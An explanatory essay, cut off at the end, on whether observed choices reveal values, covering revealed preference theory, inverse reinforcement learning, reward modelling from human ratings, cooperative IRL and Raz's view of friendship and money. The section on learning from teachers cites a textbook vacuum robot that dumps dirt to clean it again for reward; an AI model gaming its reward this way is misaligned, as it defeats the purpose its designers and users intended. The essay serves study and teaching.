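# Whether observed choices reveal what people value, and what this means for machines that learn values from behaviour

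## What does it mean to say that a choice reveals a preference?

Revealed preference is a method for working out what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper takes an apple when an orange was also on the stall, an economist using the method records a preference for the apple without asking the shopper. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938 for the study of consumer demand. Economists still use it to predict purchases and judge policies, and many software designers now rely on the same inference to build systems that learn what users want by watching what they do.

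Suppose someone offers Maria a million dollars to end her friendship with Tom, and she refuses. An observer can record her menu, meaning the set of options she could have chosen from, and the option she took. This record doesn't establish that she ranks the friendship above a million dollars, because she would have made the same choice if she thought the offer was a hoax, feared what her other friends would say, or had once promised her mother never to drop anyone for money. She might also have refused because she thinks friends and money are not things one weighs against each other, an attitude that the philosopher Joseph Raz considered part of being a friend.

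### What consistent choices prove

By the 1930s, most economists explained what people buy by how they rank the available goods, and they used "utility" as a numerical label for the ranking. Nobody knew how to measure utility, so Samuelson concluded that economics lacked a firm empirical basis. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, he set out to derive the theory's predictions about demand from observable choices, without mentioning utility or preference.

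His tool was a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who picks x when y is available must never, on another occasion, pick y when x is available. In a shop, "available" means affordable. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. She could have bought six apples and one pear for $8. The next week the prices swap, and she buys six apples and one pear for $13, although her old basket would have cost only $8. She has violated the axiom, because she could afford each basket when she bought the other, and no fixed ranking can put each above the other.

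The same idea works without prices. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state it for any finite set of options and every menu that can be formed from them. Under the contraction condition, a person who picks an option from one menu also picks it from any smaller menu that is drawn from the first and still contains that option. For a person who always picks exactly one option, this condition is equivalent to the weak axiom.

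Suppose a diner picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie. If she meets the condition, she also picks soup when only the pie has run out, and when only the salad has. If the soup has run out, she can pick either of the other two. With three options there are 24 possible patterns of choice (three ways to choose from the full menu, times two ways for each of the three pairs). Six of these patterns meet the condition, and each matches a different one of the six ways to rank the dishes from best to worst.

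The central result of the theory is that a person's choices fit some ranking if and only if they satisfy the contraction condition. To prove that the condition guarantees a ranking, we rank x above y if the person picks x from the menu of just those two. This fails to produce a ranking only if there is a cycle, say soup over salad, salad over pie and pie over soup. But the diner must pick something from the menu of all three. If she picks soup, the condition implies that she also picks soup over pie, which contradicts her choice of pie. Picking salad or pie leads to a similar contradiction, so there is no cycle. The condition also implies that whatever she picks from a longer menu, she picks over each other item on it when offered just the two, so her choice is the highest-ranked item on that menu.

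Real purchase data are patchier than this, because shoppers never face a menu of exactly three baskets. Their purchases can therefore satisfy the weak axiom and still contain a cycle, and Samuelson could not derive a symmetry he wanted in how the price of one good affects demand for another. At first he said he could not see that the symmetry mattered much. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that also rules out cycles running through a chain of purchases, which completed the theory. Samuelson then said he had been after the full theory all along. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. As Beck remarks, a programme meant to get rid of utility ended up supplying the tools for computing it. Economists now routinely estimate a utility function from the menus they have observed and use it to predict choices from menus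 they have not.

The theorem gives a ranking that the person acts as if she were consulting, but it doesn't show that she consults one. Some orderly methods of choosing don't even produce a ranking, as Rubinstein and Salant show with a traveller looking for a hotel. She first eliminates any hotel if another on the list has more stars and a lower price, and then applies a complicated rule to the rest. Suppose the rule favours A over B, B over C, and C over A, and that B has more stars and a lower price than C. With all three on the list, she eliminates C and takes A. If B is fully booked, C stays on the list and she takes C over A. Her choices break the contraction condition, but they are systematic, and an observer who knew what type of procedure she was using could recover both steps from them. The observer would need different rules of inference from the usual ones, because what a choice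 reveals depends on how the observer supposes the person chose.

Maria's refusal can't be inconsistent on its own, because it is a single choice between two options. It fits a ranking that puts Tom above the million, but some ranking would have fitted whichever option she chose.

### Three things that go by the name of preference

Much of the difficulty in saying what a choice reveals comes from using the word "preference" for a pattern in someone's choices, for a comparison in her mind, and for what is good for her.

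We can use a pattern in someone's choices to predict their further choices, as long as the circumstances stay roughly the same. If Maria has turned down a dozen such offers, she will probably turn down the thirteenth. But we can infer very little from the pattern about why she does so. *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of a person who joins a riot against the government. It is trivially true that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government. He may only think it dangerous to be seen not joining in.

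A mental preference is an attitude, and people can have one even where there is no choice to make. They prefer one season to another, or have views on what they would do as emperor of Rome. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has given the most developed account of mental preference in economics. He defines it as a total subjective comparative evaluation, which is a person's own ranking of the alternatives based on everything she finds relevant. Such a preference can explain a choice and support predictions about new situations where old habits no longer apply. But it gives only a coarse picture of a person, because the ranking combines all her considerations. Maria's ranking takes in both her promise to her mother and her affection for Tom, so the promise could lead her to rank refusal first even if she had grown tired of him. Her preference therefore doesn't establish her valuation of the friendship,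 meaning how she regards its worth.

What is good for Maria is a third matter, though economists have often treated it as settled by the other two. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, their standard practice is to assume that people have stable preferences and then use the satisfaction of those preferences as the main measure of well-being. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen spent decades criticising this step from preference to well-being. His criticism relies on a distinction between sympathy and commitment, which Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*. With sympathy, another person's welfare affects your own, so helping them also makes you better off. With commitment, you act because you think you ought to, and you may end up worse off by any measure, including your own satisfaction. If Maria refused the money out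 of commitment, her refusal was fully deliberate and her own, but an observer cannot infer from it whether the money would have improved her life.

A person's choices can be perfectly consistent and still go against what they value. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone with a clear notion of what makes them happy, which an observer can even measure, who always chooses the option that scores lowest. The cause might be a fault in their mental "operating system", or a rule of thumb unrelated to their desires. This person passes every consistency test, so the theorem supplies a ranking that fits all their choices. That ranking is the reverse of their real one. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that consistency alone cannot establish that a ranking inferred from choices matches the person's real ranking rather than reversing it.

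Their other example is closer to ordinary life. An employer receives two candidates' files, stacked alphabetically, and chooses candidate A without opening either file, because the employer likes whatever is on top of a pile. An observer who describes the options as two people records a preference for A over B, though the employer saw only two positions in a stack.

So the observer needs to know what the chooser believes. In Beck's version of this argument, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. A vegetarian's choice to order falafel also depends on a belief. If the vegetarian stopped believing that falafel contains no meat, the order would change even though the preference for vegetarian food had not.

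Inferring a person's beliefs from behaviour requires knowing their preferences. A man who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain and dislike getting wet, or he may expect sunshine and burn easily. Each act is a single piece of evidence about two unknowns, so the observer has to establish one by some other means before inferring the other. In Maria's case, it matters a good deal whether she believed that the million dollars existed.

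### Whether economics needs the mental kind

Some economists and philosophers reply that all this is beside the point because economics never needed mental preferences. The best-known statement of this view is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005), which holds that psychology may give economists ideas, but only evidence about choices counts for or against an economic model. The philosopher Christopher Clarke adds that "preference" is a technical term in economics, where ascribing a preference to someone means saying what she would choose in certain circumstances. An economist who uses the word that way at work can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean it in the ordinary sense.

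Thoma (2021) gives the most careful defence in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Economists can treat the processes as a black box and study the resulting choices. This makes their theory more general, because the same mathematics applies to any consistent chooser, including rats and pigeons.

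Thoma also argues that the preferences in economic models are too finely specified to be mental states. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate can easily explain that Thoma likes the taste of coffee better but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. In a model whose options are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices would be inconsistent. To restore consistency, the modeller has to include in each option whether there is a meeting, how much caffeine the drink contains, whether the milk is running low, and whether there is a tea drinker in the room whom she hopes to impress. Nobody has attitudes to options specified in that much detail. People have simple likes and aims, which explain their behaviour. Thoma concludes that the modeller's preferences are best read as a compact description of choices, from which one may then infer the likes and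 aims.

Critics have two standard objections, one about beliefs and one about causes. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts part of the first. She agrees that a modeller must describe the options in a way that respects what the chooser believes about them (Sam chose "avocado cream"), but argues that preference itself is still a matter of choice despite this limited appeal to the mind. Beck doubts that the appeal stays limited. Sam believes many things about the spoonful, and the modeller has to decide which of them belong in the description. Thoma's rule is to include those that would change the choice. But those are the features Sam cares about, so the modeller is using information about Sam's motives without calling it that.

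If "she prefers coffee" only means that she chooses coffee, it can't explain why she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that explanations need not cite causes, and that fitting a single choice into a larger pattern is enough to explain it. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949 with the metaphor of a map of England, which explains the terrain even though the mapmaker worked only from the terrain.

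Other defenders have tried to show that choice patterns can be causes after all. Beck replies that two choices can go together without one causing the other. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and also chooses a coin toss for coffee or nothing over one for tea or nothing. A defender might say that the first choice produces the second. But suppose we changed only the drink she takes, for instance by nudging her hand so that it closes on the tea. We wouldn't expect her to switch to the tea toss, because the nudge doesn't change whatever inside the black box favours coffee, and that was producing both choices.

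This also matters for prediction. If the flatmate had only ever watched Thoma on days without meetings, "always ranks coffee above tea" would describe the record perfectly. As a claim about what drives her choices, it would be false, and the first important meeting would expose the error. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which physicists also cannot observe directly but take to be real because their best theories rely on them. Thinking of preferences this way gives an observer a reason to ask what else in a person's mind might affect their choices before trusting the pattern in a new situation.

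Economic theory also refers to preferences that no choice could reveal. In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, two players each pick a or b. Both players most want to pick a together, would next prefer to pick b together, and dislike a mismatch. If they settle on b, an economist will want to call the result bad, since each would be happier if both picked a. But neither player chooses between "both a" and "both b", because neither controls the other's move. Hausman makes a similar point about elections, where people's votes depend on who they want to win but no voter chooses the winner. *How mindless is standard economics really?* concludes, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal, and that economists already draw on other evidence.

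Beck has the stronger argument about explanation, and the welfare examples seem to show decisively that choices alone can't establish that a person is better off. But neither point gives someone who forecasts supermarket demand a reason to work differently. Conditions in a supermarket change slowly, errors show up in the next week's sales, and the forecast doesn't depend on why people buy coffee.

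### Forecasting someone and serving them

Treating patterns of choice as preferences is easiest to defend when the only goal is prediction. The defence is weaker for a system that is supposed to act for somebody. Suppose a person always chooses whatever makes them least happy. A forecaster who ranks those options as the person's favourites will still predict every choice correctly, and so loses nothing by the mistake. An assistant that tries to satisfy the same ranking will make the person as unhappy as it can, and a more capable assistant will make them unhappier.

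*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a "smart" pantry that is meant to learn its owner's preferences from what they eat and stock the kitchen to match. Suppose the owner eats a bag of crisps every evening without much noticing. The pantry can predict this very accurately, but the prediction is a doubtful guide to what it should buy. Buying more crisps also puts more within reach, which makes the prediction look even better. The demand forecaster's mistakes come to light when customers do something it didn't predict. Because the pantry partly determines what its owner eats, the owner has fewer chances to depart from its predictions, and a mistake can keep confirming itself.

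The same gap appears whenever designers train a system to predict one thing but want another. *The Inversion Problem* also mentions recommender systems, which predict clicks although their makers want to know what users prefer. Another of its examples is software that learns to reproduce the diagnoses a radiologist makes in the moment, including when tired, although hospitals want the radiologist's considered judgement. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the technology is not at fault in such cases. The algorithms are sophisticated and accurate, but they fail to reflect what users prefer because psychological biases shaped the behaviour they learned from.

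Thoma's position is compatible with this. On her account, the preferences a modeller assigns to a person summarise what that person does, and identifying the likes and aims behind them takes a further inference. A forecaster can often skip that inference, but a system meant to serve someone's values has to make it, because the likes and aims are what it is supposed to serve.

Designers can try to correct for bias by finding out where people make mistakes and allowing for them. Maria's case is different from the crisp-eater's. She wasn't tired or distracted when she turned the money down, and she would do it again after a night's sleep. Her refusal would remain even if designers corrected their model of her for every known bias. They would then have to decide whether the system's reward function, the numerical score by which it represents what she wants, should value Tom at more than a million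 dollars.

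## How do machines infer what people value from what they do?

Designers who wanted to build Maria's reward function from her behaviour would probably start with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls IRL the primary paradigm of value learning for AI. To take a simpler example than friendship, suppose an observer wants to learn what Maria cares about on her drive to work.

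### From rewards to behaviour and back

Researchers who use IRL describe a person's circumstances as a Markov decision process. It has states, which are the situations Maria can be in (at home, on the motorway, at work), and actions, which are the things she can do in each state. Each action leads to each possible next state with some probability. Turning on to the motorway might lead to a clear road nine times out of ten and to a jam otherwise. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

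Maria may take an action for the sake of what it leads to. Turning on to the motorway is no fun in itself, but it gets her to work sooner. The quantity Q(s, a) allows for this. It is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

The value of a state is the highest Q among the actions available there. A perfectly rational driver always picks the action with the highest Q.

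In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply the reward function and a computer searches for a good policy by trial and error. This works for chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. But as Rawat and Rust point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the right reward is often unclear, as when the task is getting a robot to scramble an egg. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem by starting from someone's optimal behaviour and looking for the reward function it optimises.

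A system could instead copy Maria's policy. But if she always crosses the bridge and the bridge closes, the copied policy is useless, whereas a system that has inferred that she wants to save time can find another route.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This suits an expert who always chooses the best action. But Maria takes the motorway on some days and the coast road on others, and no fixed reward function makes each road clearly better than the other.

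### Learning from imperfect choices

Most later methods assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they usually choose better options but not always. The probability that Maria takes action a in state s is

P(a) = exp(α × Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(α × Q(s, b)) over every action b on her menu]

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter α measures how reliably she picks the best option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking it.

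*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines this formula with Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a probability for each possible reward function. Each time Maria acts, the observer multiplies each probability by the probability of her action under that reward function, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes and the coast road 30, and each minute of driving reduces Maria's reward by 0.1 units. The observer considers two possibilities. If she is indifferent to scenery, her reward is −2 for the motorway and −3 for the coast road. If the sea view adds 2 units, her reward for the coast road is −1 and the motorway is still −2. With α = 1, she takes the coast road with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%, if she is indifferent, and 73% if she likes the view.

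The observer begins by giving a 20% chance to her liking the view. On Monday she takes the coast road, and the chance becomes

(0.2 × 0.73) / (0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.27) = 0.40

If she takes it again on Tuesday and Wednesday, the figure rises to 65% and then 83%. If she takes the motorway on Thursday, it falls back to 65%.

A navigation app can use these probabilities before it is sure of Maria's reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best one for the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. After Monday, the coast road averages 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × (−1) = −2.2, which is worse than the motorway's −2, so the app should still send Maria down the motorway. After Tuesday, the coast road's average rises to −1.7, so the app should switch to it.

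Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The simulated agents were deliberately imperfect. One stopped learning before it had found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method and produced better policies. Ramachandran and Amir could check this because they had generated the true rewards themselves, but nobody has a record of a person's true values to check against.

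Maximum causal entropy IRL, a related method, was the most popular version of IRL by 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). The designer lists features of a trip, such as minutes of driving and miles by the sea, and the computer searches for a weight for each. It starts with a guess, works out what trips a driver with those weights would make, and compares them with Maria's. If her trips contain more miles by the sea than the predicted ones, it raises the weight on that feature. It repeats these steps until the average of each feature is the same in the predicted trips as in hers. Many policies would produce those averages, so the method selects the most random one to avoid building in any pattern that the data don't require. That policy has the Boltzmann form.

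Researchers first used this approach to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a held-out sample. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### The same formula in economics and in chatbots

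Economists used this formula well before computer scientists took up the inverse problem. Daniel McFadden applied it to single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in a 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. Economists use such models, called dynamic discrete choice models, to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, so past data offered little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues, in work that Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what Danes want from cars under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions.

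In an economist's model, Maria always takes the option that is best for her at that moment, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best. Perhaps she has a podcast to finish on Monday. The economist represents such private reasons by adding a random "shock" to each option. If the shocks follow a particular lopsided bell curve, her choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this model and maximum-entropy IRL, with their scales matched, predict exactly the same behaviour, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them.

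The models explain the behaviour differently, though. For the economist, Maria has a hidden reason for her occasional trip along the coast. In maximum-entropy IRL, she gets a bonus for being unpredictable, but Rawat and Rust can't see why a person would care about that. For a single choice like this one, Ramachandran and Amir's model gives the same probabilities as the other two, but they would treat the trip as a possible slip. The difference matters to a navigation app acting for Maria, because it should steer her away from a slip but leave her alone if she has a reason.

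Companies that train language models on human ratings also rely on the Boltzmann formula. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt, x and y, and picks the better one. This is a choice from a menu of two, and the usual model of it is

P(x over y) = exp(R(x)) / (exp(R(x)) + exp(R(y)))

If x scores one point more than y, raters should pick x 73% of the time, just as Maria takes the coast road 73% of the time when it is one unit better for her. The company trains a neural network to assign scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly. These scores are revealed preferences in Samuelson's sense, with noise added. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore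 can't show whether a good poem is worth more to the rater than a good recipe.

### What the observer has to assume

The observer reached 40% on Monday by making assumptions about Maria's menu, her beliefs, her planner (the process that turns her reward function into behaviour) and which reward functions she might have. Every method of this kind needs these four assumptions, and changing any one of them changes what the observer infers from the same trip.

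Suppose the motorway was closed on Monday. Maria then had only one way to get to work, so her taking it is no evidence of how she feels about the view, and the figure should have stayed at 20%. An observer who didn't know about the closure would have wrongly doubled it. In practice, it is harder to establish which options a person had. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, point out that road networks contain enormous numbers of overlapping paths, and that an analyst doesn't observe which ones a traveller considered. Some models avoid listing whole paths by treating a trip as a series of turns, but the analyst still has to specify which turns were open.

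Or suppose the motorway was clear, but Maria had heard that it would take 40 minutes. She would then probably have taken the coast road whether or not she liked the view, so the observer should move only from 20% to 25%. Economists usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. According to Rawat and Rust, newer methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating those probabilities, still implicitly depend on this assumption. When researchers already know the reward, they can instead infer people's beliefs from their choices. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used their choices of where to serve to infer what they believed about their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' mistakes.

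The planner is the hardest of the four to check. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that nobody can infer a reward function from a policy without assuming how the reward function leads to the policy. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise reward, is not experimenting, and follows the same policy throughout. They also have to choose α. If the observer had set α at 5 instead of 1, Monday's trip alone would have raised the chance that Maria likes the view to 97%. With α at −1, which describes someone who tends to choose the worse option, the same trip would have lowered it to 8%. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that behaviour alone can't determine which planner is right.

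The list of possible reward functions can also be too short. Perhaps Maria takes the coast road to give a colleague a lift. The observer's list didn't include this reason, so Bayes' rule can't raise its probability, and after ten trips along the coast the observer would be more than 99.9% sure that she loves the sea. Designers choose the list and the starting probabilities, so they can leave out what they haven't thought of, but they can also build in what they already know. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir assumed that similar situations have similar rewards, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

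### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even if all four assumptions are right, behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this is true even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Some of the remaining ambiguities are harmless, depending on how the designer wants to use the inferred reward function.

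Maria's choices don't determine the scale of her rewards, because multiplying all the rewards by ten and dividing α by ten leaves every probability in the Boltzmann formula unchanged. This does no harm if a system acts only for her, since the best policy is the same at any scale, but it matters when a system weighs her rewards against someone else's. Suppose a city's traffic software sets α at 1 for everybody and adds up the drivers' rewards. It will infer larger rewards for a driver who chooses very consistently than for an erratic one, and will favour her, although she may care no more about her journey than he does.

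A less obvious ambiguity is whether someone values an action as a means or as an end. De Font-Reaulx imagines Miriam getting a flu vaccine. She wants to avoid the flu, but an IRL system might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. Suppose that the discomfort of the jab has a value of −1 for her, the flu has a value of −10, and the jab cuts her risk of flu from 50% to 10%. Having the jab then has an expected value of −1 − 1 = −2, against −5 for going without. A different reward function could assign 3 to having the jab and 0 to everything else, including flu. The jab is 3 units better than going without under both functions, so Miriam makes the same choice.

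This is a case of potential-based shaping. To construct one, we assign any number Φ(s) to each state and change the rewards as follows:

new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

Each state's Φ is counted once when the person arrives and again, with the opposite sign, when she leaves. Over a whole sequence of actions, these terms cancel except for the Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever she does. Kang sets out a theorem that the choice of Φ is the only ambiguity in the maximum-entropy model once the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the scale are fixed.

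Shaping is harmless as long as the world stays the same. Suppose a new strain of flu makes the vaccine useless, leaving the risk at 50% either way. Under Miriam's real reward function, the jab is now worth −6 and going without is worth −5, so she should skip it. The shaped reward function still gives 3 units for the jab, so a system that used it would keep booking her appointments. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its rewards in a city and then fails in the countryside, where traffic behaves differently.

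Machine-learning researchers have tried to separate the two parts during training. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained to match an expert's behaviour failed completely, but one with a separately learned reward developed a new way of crawling. However, Kang shows that the guarantee behind the second method holds only if rewards depend on states and not on actions, the outcome of each action is certain, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact optimum.

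Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. In Rust's study it was the cost of a new engine. Kang calls this a normalisation, not a restriction, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that the assumption rules out no pattern of behaviour. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly and still make wrong predictions when conditions change, which matters more to anyone who wants to know what Miriam values. Where possible, it is better to observe the same person in two sufficiently different environments, which determines the reward function up to a constant. Observing Miriam before and after the new strain would show whether she wanted the jab for its own sake.

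Such tests remain uncommon in research on route choice, the field with perhaps the best data. Tran and colleagues find good evidence that current methods can learn rewards that vary with context and can plan across large road networks, but little evidence on how well the results hold up after an intervention or on another network. Rawat and Rust cite successes in economics, where models estimated on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treated group would behave.

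### Learning from someone who is trying to teach

Much of the interest in IRL among AI safety researchers comes from a proposal to use it to learn human values, which Owain Evans and a co-author associate most of all with Stuart Russell. The proposal exists because people are bad at writing down what they want. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that, before using a machine we can't easily interfere with, we had better be sure that its purpose "is the purpose which we really desire". In a textbook example by Russell and Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. If designers can't state the right objective, perhaps a machine can learn it from how people behave.

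*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Dragan and Abbeel, 2016) describes two problems with plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The first is that a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning could end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of maximising the person's reward. The harder problem is that IRL assumes the person goes about her business efficiently, as if no robot were there. Making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher slows down, explains, and shows the robot where the spare beans are.

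They therefore describe the situation as a game for two players who receive the same reward. The human knows the reward function, while the robot has only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Because the reward is shared, the robot has reason to watch and ask questions, and the human has reason to teach.

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. If the person maximizes the value of her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her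 turn is worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own turn and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing a task as an expert would do it alone is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot is designed to learn from that behaviour. Designers should therefore expect users to act differently when they are teaching. If Maria once takes a slow road to show her navigation app that the road exists, the app will infer that she likes slow roads if it is designed to treat every trip as an ordinary drive to work.

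The original version of the game was very hard to compute and assumed a perfectly rational human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and showed how to relax the assumption of rationality. In the paper's larger problems, the simulated human taught, the robot interpreted the actions as teaching, and the human ended up better off. The designer still has to specify how the human chooses and supply the list of possible rewards. In the office, that list is the values of θ, each of which sets a rate at which the person would exchange paperclips for staples. The robot can learn that rate to any precision, but no value of θ represents her refusing to exchange them at any rate because she thinks the two can't be compared, so the robot can't learn that she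 would refuse.

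## What does a refusal to trade say about what someone values?

Most people would refuse to sell a friend, though few would refuse on principle to exchange paperclips for staples. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people refuse to sell a friend because they think friends and money can't be compared, not because they rank the friend above the money. He held that people who think otherwise are incapable of having friends. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, replies that a good friendship is worth far more than money. She and Raz largely agree about what people do when someone offers to buy a friend, but disagree about the valuation behind it.

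Two goods are incomparable (Raz says "incommensurable") if neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other positive comparison holds between them. Philosophers call Raz's view constitutive incomparability because it holds that part of having a friendship is treating it as incomparable with money. "Money" here means the luxuries Maria could buy with it, such as a new car or a cruise. If she needed the million for an operation to save her mother's life, she would really be choosing between Tom and her mother, and Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, thinks she should clearly take the money in that case.

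### Raz's argument

Raz starts with how people react when someone offers them money to give up a friend. They refuse, and are indignant that anyone thought they might accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a similar case, in which someone offers a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. People also refuse to buy friendship. If a stranger offered to become Maria's friend for $100, she would turn him down.

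Yet the same people accept exchanges that have much the same effect. Many would move to a distant city for a better-paid job, knowing that some friendships won't survive the move. Most would refuse a lump sum to expose themselves to a known carcinogen, but many accept higher wages for work that exposes them to one. And people who would never take money to let someone die would still limit how much they'd spend to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine.

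Raz explains the difference by what the acts express. Burning a flag expresses anger at a country's policies, although the cloth is worth little. In the same way, taking cash for Tom would express that he was for sale. Moving away for a job expresses only that friendship is one part of a life that also contains work, and that people may balance the two in their own way. Society fixes these meanings through shared beliefs, folklore, high culture and metaphor, and the meanings help define what friendship is. So on Raz's view, someone who would sell Tom has some other kind of relationship with him, rather than being a friend who behaves badly.

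A refusal can express high regard for friendship only if it rests on some belief about the two goods, and Raz identifies that belief by elimination. If Maria thought Tom was worth less than the money, or exactly as much, refusing would show no special regard for him. If she thought he was worth more, she ought to be glad to buy a friendship like his, given the chance. Since she refuses to buy as well as to sell, the only belief left is that the two can't be compared. Raz concludes that having friends requires this belief, just as it requires respect for the other person.

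He does not conclude that everyone must regard friendship and money as incomparable. Someone who says money matters more to them than friends is not mistaken, as long as they realise that this rules them out of friendship. Friendship and money may therefore be incomparable for Maria but comparable for the man who makes her the offer. Chang considers this much weaker than what philosophers usually mean by incomparability, because it varies from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how serious a problem that is. If reason permits either choice, there is still no general way to settle a conflict between the two goods, and how each person settles it depends on which social practices they have joined.

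### A ranking that fits every refusal

Raz anticipated an obvious reply. Suppose Maria thinks it best to avoid any direct exchange of friends and money, second best to have a friend, and third best to have money. If she applies these aims in that order, she ranks the possible outcomes like this:

1. She has a friend, and no direct exchange has taken place.
2. She has a million dollars, and no direct exchange has taken place.
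3. She has a friend, whom she bought with the million.
4. She has a million dollars, which she got by selling a friend.

When someone offers to buy Tom, she chooses between outcomes 1 and 4, and she keeps Tom. If she had a million dollars and no friends, and someone offered to sell her a friendship, she would choose between outcomes 2 and 3, and she would keep the million. An observer who recorded only "friend" and "million" would see her choose the friend once and the million once, which no ranking of the two can explain. Her choices are consistent if the observer also records how she would have come by each.

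Maria's refusals alone aren't even enough to establish this whole ranking. Suppose her first aim is still to avoid direct exchanges, but she would rather have money than friends. Her order is then 2, 1, 4, 3. She still prefers outcome 1 to outcome 4 and outcome 2 to outcome 3, so she refuses both to sell and to buy. Maria could therefore refuse both trades even if she would be happier with the million and keeps Tom only because she finds the exchange distasteful.

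The distant job fits this mercenary Maria better. Taking it involves no direct exchange, so someone who ranks friends above money should turn it down, yet many people take it. Chang suggests that an observer can redraw the options again to deal with this, for instance by treating a salary as a different good from a pile of cash and ranking it separately.

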